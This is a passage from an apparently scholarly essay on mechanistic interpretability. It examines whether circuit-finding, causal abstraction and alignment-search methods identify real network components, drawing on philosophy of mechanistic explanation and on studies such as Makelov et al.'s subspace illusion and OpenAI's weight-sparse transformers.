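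To test whether the difference mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that distinguished one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on the band itself. If each band had its own mechanism, the added connections should have helped mainly that band. About nine in ten of the connections found for only one band also failed to reappear when the researchers repeated the search on that band.

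The connections common to all five conditions alone recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Keeping only the connections that every search finds can therefore discard necessary ones, because different searches find different ways to complete the same computation.

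Evaluating circuits by node instead of by connection would have hidden this, because node-level evaluation keeps connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, it makes the strict core look nearly complete, even though the core's own connections can do little of the task.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers depended on blocks of neurons. In these six, circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their combined connections, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different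 rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

The researchers also copied the activations at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, by which point the model has probably already found the word. The swaps therefore show that the answer has the same form for rare and common words, but the steps that led to it could still differ. The transfer tests are better evidence about those steps.

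Those tests are also limited. Each circuit keeps or removes a connection at all token positions at once, so two bands that use the same connection at different positions would look alike. But a second task, which required the models to make verbs agree with subjects of varying frequency, gave the same general result, with 94 to 99 percent of the benefit transferring across bands of matched word length. Finding different circuits is therefore not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

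### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test of an explanation. An algorithm passes if its variables correspond to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part. The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the result is compared with the algorithm's prediction.

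A standard example is a task with four items, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether L and R agree. L is true and R is false for the items A, A, B, C, while L is false and R is true for D, E, F, F, so the answer to both is "no". If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first input but takes L from the second, L and R are both false and the answer becomes "yes". A network that uses this algorithm should also change its answer to "yes" when the researcher makes the same swap in whatever part of it stores L.

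Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. It is a stricter test than comparing ordinary outputs, because the algorithm has to predict the network's answer when part of one run is swapped into another.

The part that stores L need not be a neuron. Suppose that true is +1 and false is −1, and that two neurons have activations h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R, which may be negative. The input A, A, B, C gives (0, 2), and D, E, F, F gives (0, −2). Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. Swapping the second gives (0, −2), so L and R still disagree. Under the algorithm, swapping L should give "yes", but neither neuron swap does.

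If the researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them, the new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals L, and (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals R. Replacing only L with its value from the second input gives L = −1 and R = −1. Converting back to the original axes gives activations of (−2, 0), and the network answers "yes". The variable L was present in the network, but it was spread across both neurons.

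Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Replace the coordinates for one variable in the first run with those from the second, rotate back, and let the network finish.
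4. Adjust the rotation to make the network more likely to give the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. Leave the network's own weights alone.
5. After many repetitions, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

The method can find distributed variables that patching single neurons would miss. But training searches for any rotation that produces the right answers after a swap, whether or not the network normally uses the resulting coordinates.

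### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can create a variable instead of finding one. They begin with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ appears to carry the number from input to output.

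To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes the activations h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v,

where h′ is the list of activations on the other input. Suppose the network is running on 1 and the researcher patches in a value from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The variation in h₁, which normally has no effect, has switched on h₂, which is normally silent. Judged by the output alone, this direction carries the number just as well as h₃ does.

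Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the name mover heads rely on a signal about which of the two names came first. Distributed alignment search found a direction for this signal in a block of neurons in layer 8, which earlier research had given no important role, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect, which was the part that the output weights cancel for the block and the part that the name movers can't read for the stream. The table gives the average reduction in the margin between the two names. A reduction above 100 percent means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

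| What the researchers patched | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the stream keeps nearly all its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole stream gives a similar result. The direction in the block loses most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer, so the block probably doesn't normally pass on the signal. Such an illusion can easily arise in this block because it has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, which means at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

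This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing did not find them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is often close to a change along one direction of a block's activations. That change worked only because of the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway through a layer that never stored the fact.

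In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights cancel, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. To show this, they applied the removal test to h₃, the one unit in the toy network that everyone agreed was genuine. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ is partly disconnected by this definition. After they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8, or 20 percent of the original effect, so h₃ failed the test.

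This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the illusory direction. This happens because the network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), and both candidates point along it once the disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Either way, the removal test can't be used to tell the two apart in the toy network.

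Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the toy network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the block's activations with those of the residual stream. If we accept the boundary between the block and the stream, the illusion is therefore clearer in GPT-2 than in the toy network meant to explain it.

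Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence, because patching the block's direction changed at most 4.2 percent of the model's answers. They would call this a failure to find any structure, and they note that their own study of another model reached about 85 percent accuracy. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the signal, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. That seems right, and a 46.7 percent change in the margin is large enough to mislead a researcher looking for contributing parts. The two groups disagree partly about the purpose of the patch. The direction works to some extent for controlling the output, but the evidence from the whole block counts strongly against the claim that it normally carries the signal.

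### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any alignment map, meaning any reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They proved that under five assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task:

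- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates.
- The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

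The theorem covers swaps that use values from other inputs, which are the swaps researchers perform in practice. Exclusive-or shows roughly why it holds. Suppose the map gives one coordinate to the step "both" and uses the others to record the exact input. On the input (0, 1), "both" is 0. A researcher changes it to 1 by taking the value from (1, 1). No real input produces the resulting combination, so we can define the map to translate it back into any unused activations. We can pick activations that lead to an output of 0, which is what the counting algorithm outputs after this swap. If we handle every other combination in the same way, the map can match the algorithm perfectly, although the network never computed "both".

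The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding error. The assumption that every output is reachable can fail in theory, because a language model has many more possible tokens than numbers in its residual stream, but in practice models seem able to produce all their tokens.

The maps can also be learned, at least sometimes. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on matching pairs with a three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes L and R fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. A flexible map reached more than 80 percent even in a network with random weights. It failed for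 one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy there stayed around 50 percent, apparently because the map was still too simple.

The researchers also tested whether Pythia language models use a variable for the order of the names in the indirect-object task. Flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The maps therefore succeeded even where the theorem's last assumption fails.

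We learn very little about the network from a perfect score if the map is powerful enough to do the task itself. Requiring the map to be linear makes the score somewhat more informative. In the same 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Linear maps also fit how neurons work, since a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can read a linear coordinate directly. A complicated coordinate may require computation that the network never performs. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and it can exclude real variables, possibly including the curved arrangements that Bhalla and colleagues found for days and colours.

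Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small networks trained to read a property from another network's activations, and never settled it. Researchers can at least report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, and run the same search on a network with random weights.

Testing on new inputs is another useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorized particular names. But this test doesn't replace the other checks. Makelov and colleagues used linear maps and tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and the illusion was still there. A linear map that works on new inputs can therefore still act through a route that the network doesn't normally use, so researchers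 need to compare it with patching the whole part.

### Harmless differences and real rivals

Joshi and colleagues define identifiability relative to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The evidence may narrow the hypotheses to one class without showing which member is true. This failure of identifiability is not always a problem; that depends on how the members differ.

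Some differences are only in notation. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes nothing about a logic gate, and Méloux and colleagues left such cases out of their counts. Renumbering the neurons is also only a change of notation. So is describing a plane with a different pair of perpendicular directions, if a researcher claims only that the network uses the plane. But if the researcher claims that one of those directions is itself a component, the choice of directions becomes part of the explanation and needs its own evidence.

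Rival explanations predict different results for some possible experiment. The counting algorithm implies that the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0) no longer matters after its intermediate steps, while the position algorithm implies the same about (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a layer keeps all four inputs distinct, a researcher could swap the activations that distinguish the two inputs in one of these pairs and check whether anything later in the network, not just the final answer, depends on them. Flexible maps are so powerful because of the assumption that no layer loses information about the input. Under that assumption, being able to read information from a layer is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

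What counts as a rival also depends on the experiments available. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In a network, researchers who only observe activations may find that they predict when a model refuses a request, but an earlier layer could be driving both. Changing the activations can rule that out.

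Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that two explanations of a network could be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. No experiment could then distinguish the two explanations. But researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, so passing the usual swaps doesn't show that two explanations are equivalent. Many of the candidates for exclusive-or may differ under interventions that nobody has tried.

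The copying circuits are an intermediate case. They contain different connections but do the same job, which could mean that the search found several descriptions of one route or that the model has several routes. Makou and colleagues consider their evidence compatible with both. Removing any single circuit reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, so the model has no complete spare copy outside that circuit. If the model has several routes, they must share some essential connections. To find out whether the connections that differ can substitute for one another, researchers would have to remove them from several circuits, first separately and then together.

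## How separable the parts of a network are

Perhaps different searches return different parts because the network has no distinct parts to find. Bechtel and Richardson considered this possibility in 1993 in "Emergent Mechanism", a chapter of *Discovering Complexity*. They discuss connectionist networks, an older term for neural networks, as a case where decomposition and localization may fail. Every unit in such a network does the same kind of simple calculation. What the network achieves depends on the pattern of connections, so it may be impossible to assign steps of the task to particular units.

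A system that is not nearly decomposable, like the strongly coupled rooms, has no clear boundaries between its parts. Zednik points out in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* that researchers can still cut such a system into arbitrary chunks, but they will struggle to say what each contributes.

### The holist objection

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. They conclude that philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanistic explanation or accept that some biological explanations are not mechanistic. Their examples are explanations of cognitive abilities, and of disorders such as schizophrenia and autism, that depend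 essentially on the pattern of connections across the brain.

Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, calls a system non-decomposable if the behaviour of any part, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other individual parts. An average over those other parts is not enough to study such a system, unlike in Simon's building, where an investigator studying one room could get by with the average temperature of the other.

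Rathkopf proposes explaining these systems by their topology, meaning the pattern of connections among the parts, whatever the parts are like inside. The main example is a 1998 model of epidemics by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz. In a toy version, a hundred people stand in a circle, and each meets the two nearest people on either side every day. A disease passes on at every meeting, so it infects four new people a day and reaches the last person on day 25.

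Now suppose we change two of the 200 pairs who meet, so that person 0 meets 50 instead of 2, and person 52 meets 2 instead of 50. If the disease starts with person 0, it now spreads from both sides of the circle and reaches everyone by day 13. Everyone still has four contacts and the disease is no more infectious, so no fact about an individual person explains the difference.

Watts and Strogatz rewired connections at random and found the same effect on a larger scale. Rewiring a very small share of them sharply reduced the average number of steps between two people, although people's contacts still mostly knew each other. Rewiring also steeply lowered how infectious a disease had to be to reach half the population. Watts and Strogatz called these small-world networks.

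Rathkopf argues that dividing the population into clusters can't explain this, because whether a cluster catches the disease depends immediately on people outside it. That seems too strong. Someone who studies one stretch of the circle can work out how the disease will move through it once it arrives, and needs information about the rest of the circle only to predict when it will arrive. This is fairly close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability, so topology can explain something about a system that also has separable parts.

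Kostic and Khalifa, in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, accept that some topological explanations are also mechanistic. For example, the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* form a small-world network, which helps explain why information travels through its nervous system more efficiently than it would through a regular or random network. The network's nodes are neurons and its links are physical connections between them, so the explanation still cites parts and their organization.

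Kostic and Khalifa's counterexample comes from the macaque brain, where the activity of two regions can be correlated even if no nerve fibres connect them directly. In a 2011 study, researchers examined how much pairs linked only through a third region contribute to the overall pattern of correlations. They simulated thousands of random networks and attributed the size of this contribution to how often connected triplets of regions occur in the whole cortex. Kostic and Khalifa deny that this explanation is mechanistic, partly because the correlations are not at a higher level than the regions and connections that explain them.

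Topology alone probably can't explain much about a trained neural network, because two networks with the same architecture have the same graph, whatever they have learned. A topological explanation of what a network can do would also have to use the weights, perhaps by ignoring connections with small weights. Even then, it would probably be better at explaining how widely a disturbance spreads than why a model gives a specific answer, such as "Austin".

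Separable parts would not guarantee understanding either. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program uses from knowing how its code carries out that algorithm. Dividing a program into modules can help with the second. But Creel's doubt about maps of many tiny units applies even if the units are perfectly distinct, because someone with a complete list of a network's multiplications would still not know which algorithm they carry out. Large, familiar modules can fall short too, as they do in climate models. Engineers build these models from separate models of clouds, oceans and ice, then add local fixes that have no theoretical justification but may change the algorithm of the whole model.

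### Parts whose function changes with context

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that the holists have refuted only one kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism. Atomism gives each part a fixed function that researchers can specify with little reference to the rest of the system, and explains the whole by combining these functions. Burnston agrees with the holists that atomism is wrong about the brain.

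The main example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex where 94 percent of cells respond selectively to depth as well as motion. The two kinds of response are statistically independent, and stimulating the cells electrically can change an animal's judgements of depth. Neuroscientists long described MT as the region that represents motion. They can't save that description by splitting MT into a motion part and a depth part, because the same cells do both. A broader label such as "processes visual information" would fit many other regions equally well.

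Burnston's alternative, contextualism, lets a part's function change with the circumstances. It requires only that researchers can say what each part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions in different ways. The brain would then need a way to keep the functions distinct, and one possibility is timing. Suppose some cells fire equally often for light and dark, but at the peak of a background rhythm for dark and at the trough for light. Downstream cells that are sensitive to the rhythm can tell the two signals apart.

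This is a good reply to Silberstein and Chemero. It stretches the idea of decomposition, as they said mechanists might have to, but still commits mechanists to a definite claim about the parts. It also lets a neuron in a language model count as a component even if it responds to both academic citations and Korean text, provided it has an identifiable role in each context.

If a researcher could treat every input as a new context, any division of the network would count as valid. To prevent this, Burnston looks for changes of context that don't change the function. MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, so researchers can expect it to represent the depth of a moving object they have not tested. A contextual account of a neuron should support similar predictions about new inputs.

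Zednik replies that Simon classified systems by how their parts interact, but whether people discover a mechanism also depends on the methods they have. For example, Randall Beer built a simulated creature that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It moves from side to side beneath the object before settling. Sixteen equations describe the creature's 14 neurons, its position and the object's height. The neurons interact densely, and the creature's movements constantly change what it senses, so Zednik counts the whole system as non-decomposable in Simon's sense.

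Beer nevertheless split it into two parts, the environment and the creature with its brain. For each possible position of the object, Beer calculated the velocity the creature would eventually reach if its sensory input stayed frozen. The creature's actual velocity is always changing towards this value. The creature reverses direction if it spends long enough in a region where the calculated velocity is in the opposite direction, and overshoots if it passes through that region too quickly. Beer could use this to predict which changes to the network would make the creature misclassify an object.

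The example supports Zednik's point that mathematics can extend what researchers can decompose. It gives less support to the idea that they can decompose a neural network, because Beer's analysis doesn't divide the network into parts. The analysis relies on the boundary between a creature and its surroundings, which was obvious from the start.

Kästner and Crook answer the holist objection by treating decomposability as a matter of degree. They think the evidence suggests that networks are "decomposable enough" to make the search for mechanisms worthwhile, and they think only serious attempts can show how far it will succeed. This is reasonable but hard to test without a measure of how separable a network is and some idea of how much separability the search needs.

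### A standard for classifiers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose such a measure for networks that sort inputs into classes. They make one copy of the network for each class and learn which of its units to switch off, without changing any of the remaining weights. Each copy then scores an input for its own class, and the highest score wins. The decomposition has to meet three conditions:

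- **Fidelity.** The copies together must choose the same class as the original network on at least 90 percent of difficult inputs. These are the fifth of inputs on which the original's two highest logits are closest.
- **Disjointness.** For any two copies, the number of units that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps, must not exceed 0.5.
- **Non-trivial reduction.** Every copy must lose at least 30 percent of its units.

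The researchers focus on difficult inputs because two networks can agree on almost all easy inputs and still have different boundaries between classes. They get training examples near the boundary by altering an input until the network classifies it differently. They then test the midpoint between the original and altered inputs, keep the half where the classification changes, and repeat.

The paper's main language experiments used BERT-small, a small transformer, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories and news stories into four. The table compares the paper's method, which learns the masks, with standard pruning methods.

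| Task and method | Disagreement on difficult inputs | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, learned masks with all units starting equal | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| Encyclopedia, learned masks that start by favouring large weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | No |
| Encyclopedia, pruning individual weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| Encyclopedia, pruning whole units by weight and activity | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |
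| Encyclopedia, pruning whole units by their information about the class | 34.9% | 0.87 | No |
| News, learned masks with all units starting equal | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |

Pruning individual weights produces copies that reproduce the original network almost perfectly, but the 14 copies are nearly identical, so fidelity alone is not enough to show that a network has been separated into parts. Even the successful decomposition was uneven. Its copy for the worst category disagreed with the original on 51 percent of difficult inputs, and the combined vote hid most of these errors.

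Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, on small photographs in ten classes. Both failed because the copies that agreed with the original often enough overlapped almost completely. The researchers conclude that language transformers keep information about different classes in separate places, while image networks spread it over shared features.

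That conclusion goes beyond the results, since the same language model succeeded on one task and failed on the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, each copy must cover a broader range of meanings, but acknowledge that the tasks also differ in other ways. One success in four combinations of network and task is not enough to establish a difference between language and vision.

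The limit on overlap is also lenient. In the successful case, each copy keeps half of the units. Two randomly chosen halves would, on average, share a quarter of all the units and cover three quarters between them, giving an overlap of about 0.33. The measured maximum of 0.36 is close to this, so even the two most similar copies have only about 53 percent of their units in common. With 14 copies, however, the average unit belongs to seven of them. The copies are smaller networks that differ from one another, but they share too many units to resemble Simon's rooms.

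In another respect the standard is too strict, because it measures how separable classes are rather than how separable operations are. A curve detector that helps to identify both dogs and cars would belong in the copies for both classes and increase their overlap. It could still be an excellent component, with a clear operation and few strong connections to the rest of the network. The image classifiers' failure is therefore compatible with the evidence from InceptionV1's curve circuit. To measure how separable operations are, researchers would have to propose the operations first, then check how much disturbing one changes the others.

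### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also try to make networks more separable. The most developed attempt is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models on computer code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

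Sparse weights make it much easier to trace a computation over a few layers, but they don't guarantee that the network as a whole divides into independent parts. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and every possible connection, a neuron can depend on 3,000 neurons in the three layers before it. If each neuron has only three inputs, it can depend on at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. But seven layers back there are 3⁷ = 2,187 paths, enough to reach all 1,000 neurons in that layer.

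One circuit that Gao and colleagues found closes quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. A person can state each part's operation in a few words, as complex localization requires.

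Sparse models achieve the 16-fold reduction in circuit size, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger eases this trade-off.

The circuits also come from pruning, with the removed nodes held at their average activations, so they need the same faithfulness checks as other pruned circuits. A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a network can do the task with a few distinct parts, which is weak evidence that an ordinary model does it that way. Gao and colleagues trained maps that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. In early experiments, some changes to interpretable parts of the sparse model had the expected effect when the researchers carried them over to the ordinary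 model.

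## What qualifies a distributed structure as a component

Most candidate parts in an ordinary network are patterns across many neurons or weights, with no clear edges, but this alone does not disqualify them as components. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes how philosophers have moved away from picturing a mechanism as a pocket watch, whose gears each have a definite place, and now allow that a component may be distributed and may not look like an ordinary object. If shape and location don't matter, some other criterion has to separate a component from a mere piece of the system or a background condition. Neural networks are a good place to test the proposed criteria, because researchers can run almost any experiment the criteria require.

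### Mutual manipulability

The best-known criterion, which Carl Craver proposed in 2007, comes from the experiments neuroscientists do to find out whether a part belongs to a mechanism. When someone touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worm moves backwards, and a sensory neuron called ALML helps it do so. According to Craver, three conditions are enough to establish that the neuron is a component:

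- The neuron is part of the worm.
- Some change to the neuron's activity changes the worm's reversal.
- Some change to the worm's reversal changes the neuron's activity.

Craver calls such a part constitutively relevant to the behaviour. The neuron's firing is one of the events that make up the reversal, whereas the touch is an earlier cause of it.

The philosophers Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini objected to the third condition. Craver had defined a change as an ideal intervention on one thing, which may affect a second thing only through the first. They argued that nobody can intervene on a reversal in this way, because the reversal consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, and changing it means changing some of them directly. Nor can the whole reversal cause the neuron to fire, because the firing is part of the reversal and would be helping to cause itself.

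In their 2021 reply, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, treat a behaviour as a process with a start and an end, here the tap and the backward movement. Experimenters then never have to intervene on the whole. They start the process, or interfere with something in the middle of it. The three experiments have close equivalents in activation patching:

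| Experiment | On the worm | On a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the part | Silence ALML, tap the head and see whether the worm still reverses | Copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the answer changes |
| Stimulate the part | Pass current into ALML without a tap and see whether the worm reverses | Copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the right answer returns |
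| Record the part | Tap the head and see whether ALML fires as the worm reverses | Compare the activation in the two runs |

The revision also requires the activity experimenters produce or suppress to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity they record. For example, brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing never kills it. The two findings concern different ranges of firing, so together they don't describe a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons. A part that passes all these tests lies causally between the start and the end, which is what Craver and colleagues now take constitutive relevance to be.

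The choice of replacement values matters for the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found using questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero hurt the answers, but giving them values from other capital questions made almost no difference. Zero is about 21 times further from their average activation than the values they normally take on these questions. The group therefore fails the test as a mechanism for choosing "Paris" over "Stockholm". If the activations were exactly constant, a researcher could replace the neurons with one fixed vector added to the residual stream and get the same answers to every question.

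This makes the neurons look like a background condition, but failing the test does not prove that they are one, because Craver and colleagues offer the test only as a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the test can therefore admit components but never exclude anything. Craver and colleagues accept that some components fail the test. For example, removing one kidney may have no effect because the other compensates, as backup heads do. A closer parallel to the constant neurons is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling does not change the bracket, and nobody can move the bicycle by stimulating it, yet Craver and colleagues count it as a component because the process needs it as a stable support. In 2007, however, Craver classed the beating heart as a background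 condition when people complete a word from its first letters, even though they need a heart to do this.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the bracket can't be causally between pedalling and moving if pedalling has no effect on it. This seems right. If so, the revised account gives no clear reason to treat the bracket and the heart differently.

Whether the constant neurons count as components depends on what the behaviour is compared with. A worm's head is either tapped or not, but a prompt has no natural "off" state, so researchers have to choose a comparison. If the behaviour is answering "Paris" instead of "Stockholm", the neurons are a background condition. If it is naming a capital instead of, say, a river, they could still be components if they are less active on questions about rivers. Recording them on such questions would settle this. If they were equally active on all text, they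 would be more like the heart.

Baumgartner and Casini also show that a part can pass all the tests without being a component. Suppose a neuron responds to the subject of a sentence only in English prompts, and later layers use the neuron only in French prompts, where it varies for other reasons. If a researcher records the neuron in English and manipulates it in French, it will pass the tests, even with matching values. Yet it never carries information from the subject to the answer. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running all the experiments on the same prompts.

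A harder case is the disputed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. The network has activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, and the direction lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activation along this direction changes with x. Removing the direction turns the activations into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output falls from x to 0, and patching it changes the output as much as patching h₃ does. Every value along the direction is one it normally takes, so the direction passes every test on the same inputs. A researcher using matching would find a problem only by also checking each unit and noticing that h₂ is no longer 0. But this check assumes that the three units are the right axes, and Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotated set would serve equally well in this network. For distributed structures, even the matching requirement therefore depends on a prior choice of parts.

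### Detection by independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed robustness, meaning detectability by several independent methods, as a sign that something is real. Kästner and Crook look for robust patterns in networks, and Craver lists robustness among the marks of a real part. Agreement between methods counts as evidence because different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two methods each report a nonexistent part 10 percent of the time. Both will do so only 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but they can do so 10 percent of the time if their errors have a single source, in which case the second method adds no evidence.

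The curve detectors in InceptionV1 do well by this standard. Feature visualization, sorted photographs, drawn arcs and the weights all indicated that these neurons detect curves, and each method was open to a different error. For instance, the neurons could have been responding to the many clocks in the photographs, but the drawings contained no clocks.

Agreement between dictionaries of features is weaker evidence, because sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assume that a network represents properties as directions, few of which are active at once. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models violate the strongest version of this assumption, that every concept is represented linearly. If a network represented hue as a circle, both methods would split the circle into separate features, so their agreement would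 not show that the network has separate parts for those hues. Decomposing the weights is a more independent check, although it also favors explanations that use few parts at a time.

A lack of robustness is also weak grounds for excluding a candidate. Gorton found curve detectors that correspond to no single neuron, which every method that examines neurons one at a time would have missed. Sometimes a region of activation space is robust even though no division of it into features is. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features occupied much the same region in every run, but each run divided the region differently. Their result supports treating the region as real, but it doesn't support any particular set of features within it.

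### The shortest description

Another criterion is to choose the parts that give the shortest description of what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length may be a better target than sparsity, but say that no single measure may be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the criterion a philosophical basis by defining structure as compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a record of a pendulum's position at every moment. Because the equation captures a regularity in the motion, it can also predict positions that nobody recorded. A short description is not enough for understanding, since compressing a file into a zip archive shortens it without explaining it.

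The earlier example of three colours and three shapes shows how the criterion differs from sparsity and how it depends on the language of the description. If all nine combinations are equally common and equally strong, a sparse autoencoder's penalty is lower with nine features, one for each combination, than with six, one for each colour and each shape.

To measure description length, we store each dictionary once and then name the active features for every input. If a direction has 768 numbers of eight bits each, it takes 6,144 bits, so the three extra features add 18,432 bits. The cost of naming features depends on the code:

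| How the code names active features | Bits per input, six features | Bits per input, nine features | Shorter in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time from a single list | 5.17 | 3.17 | Six at first, nine after 9,216 inputs |
| One colour and one shape, from separate lists | 3.17 | 3.17 | Always six |

The second code gives the answer most people would want, but it builds in the separation of colours from shapes that the decomposition was supposed to discover.

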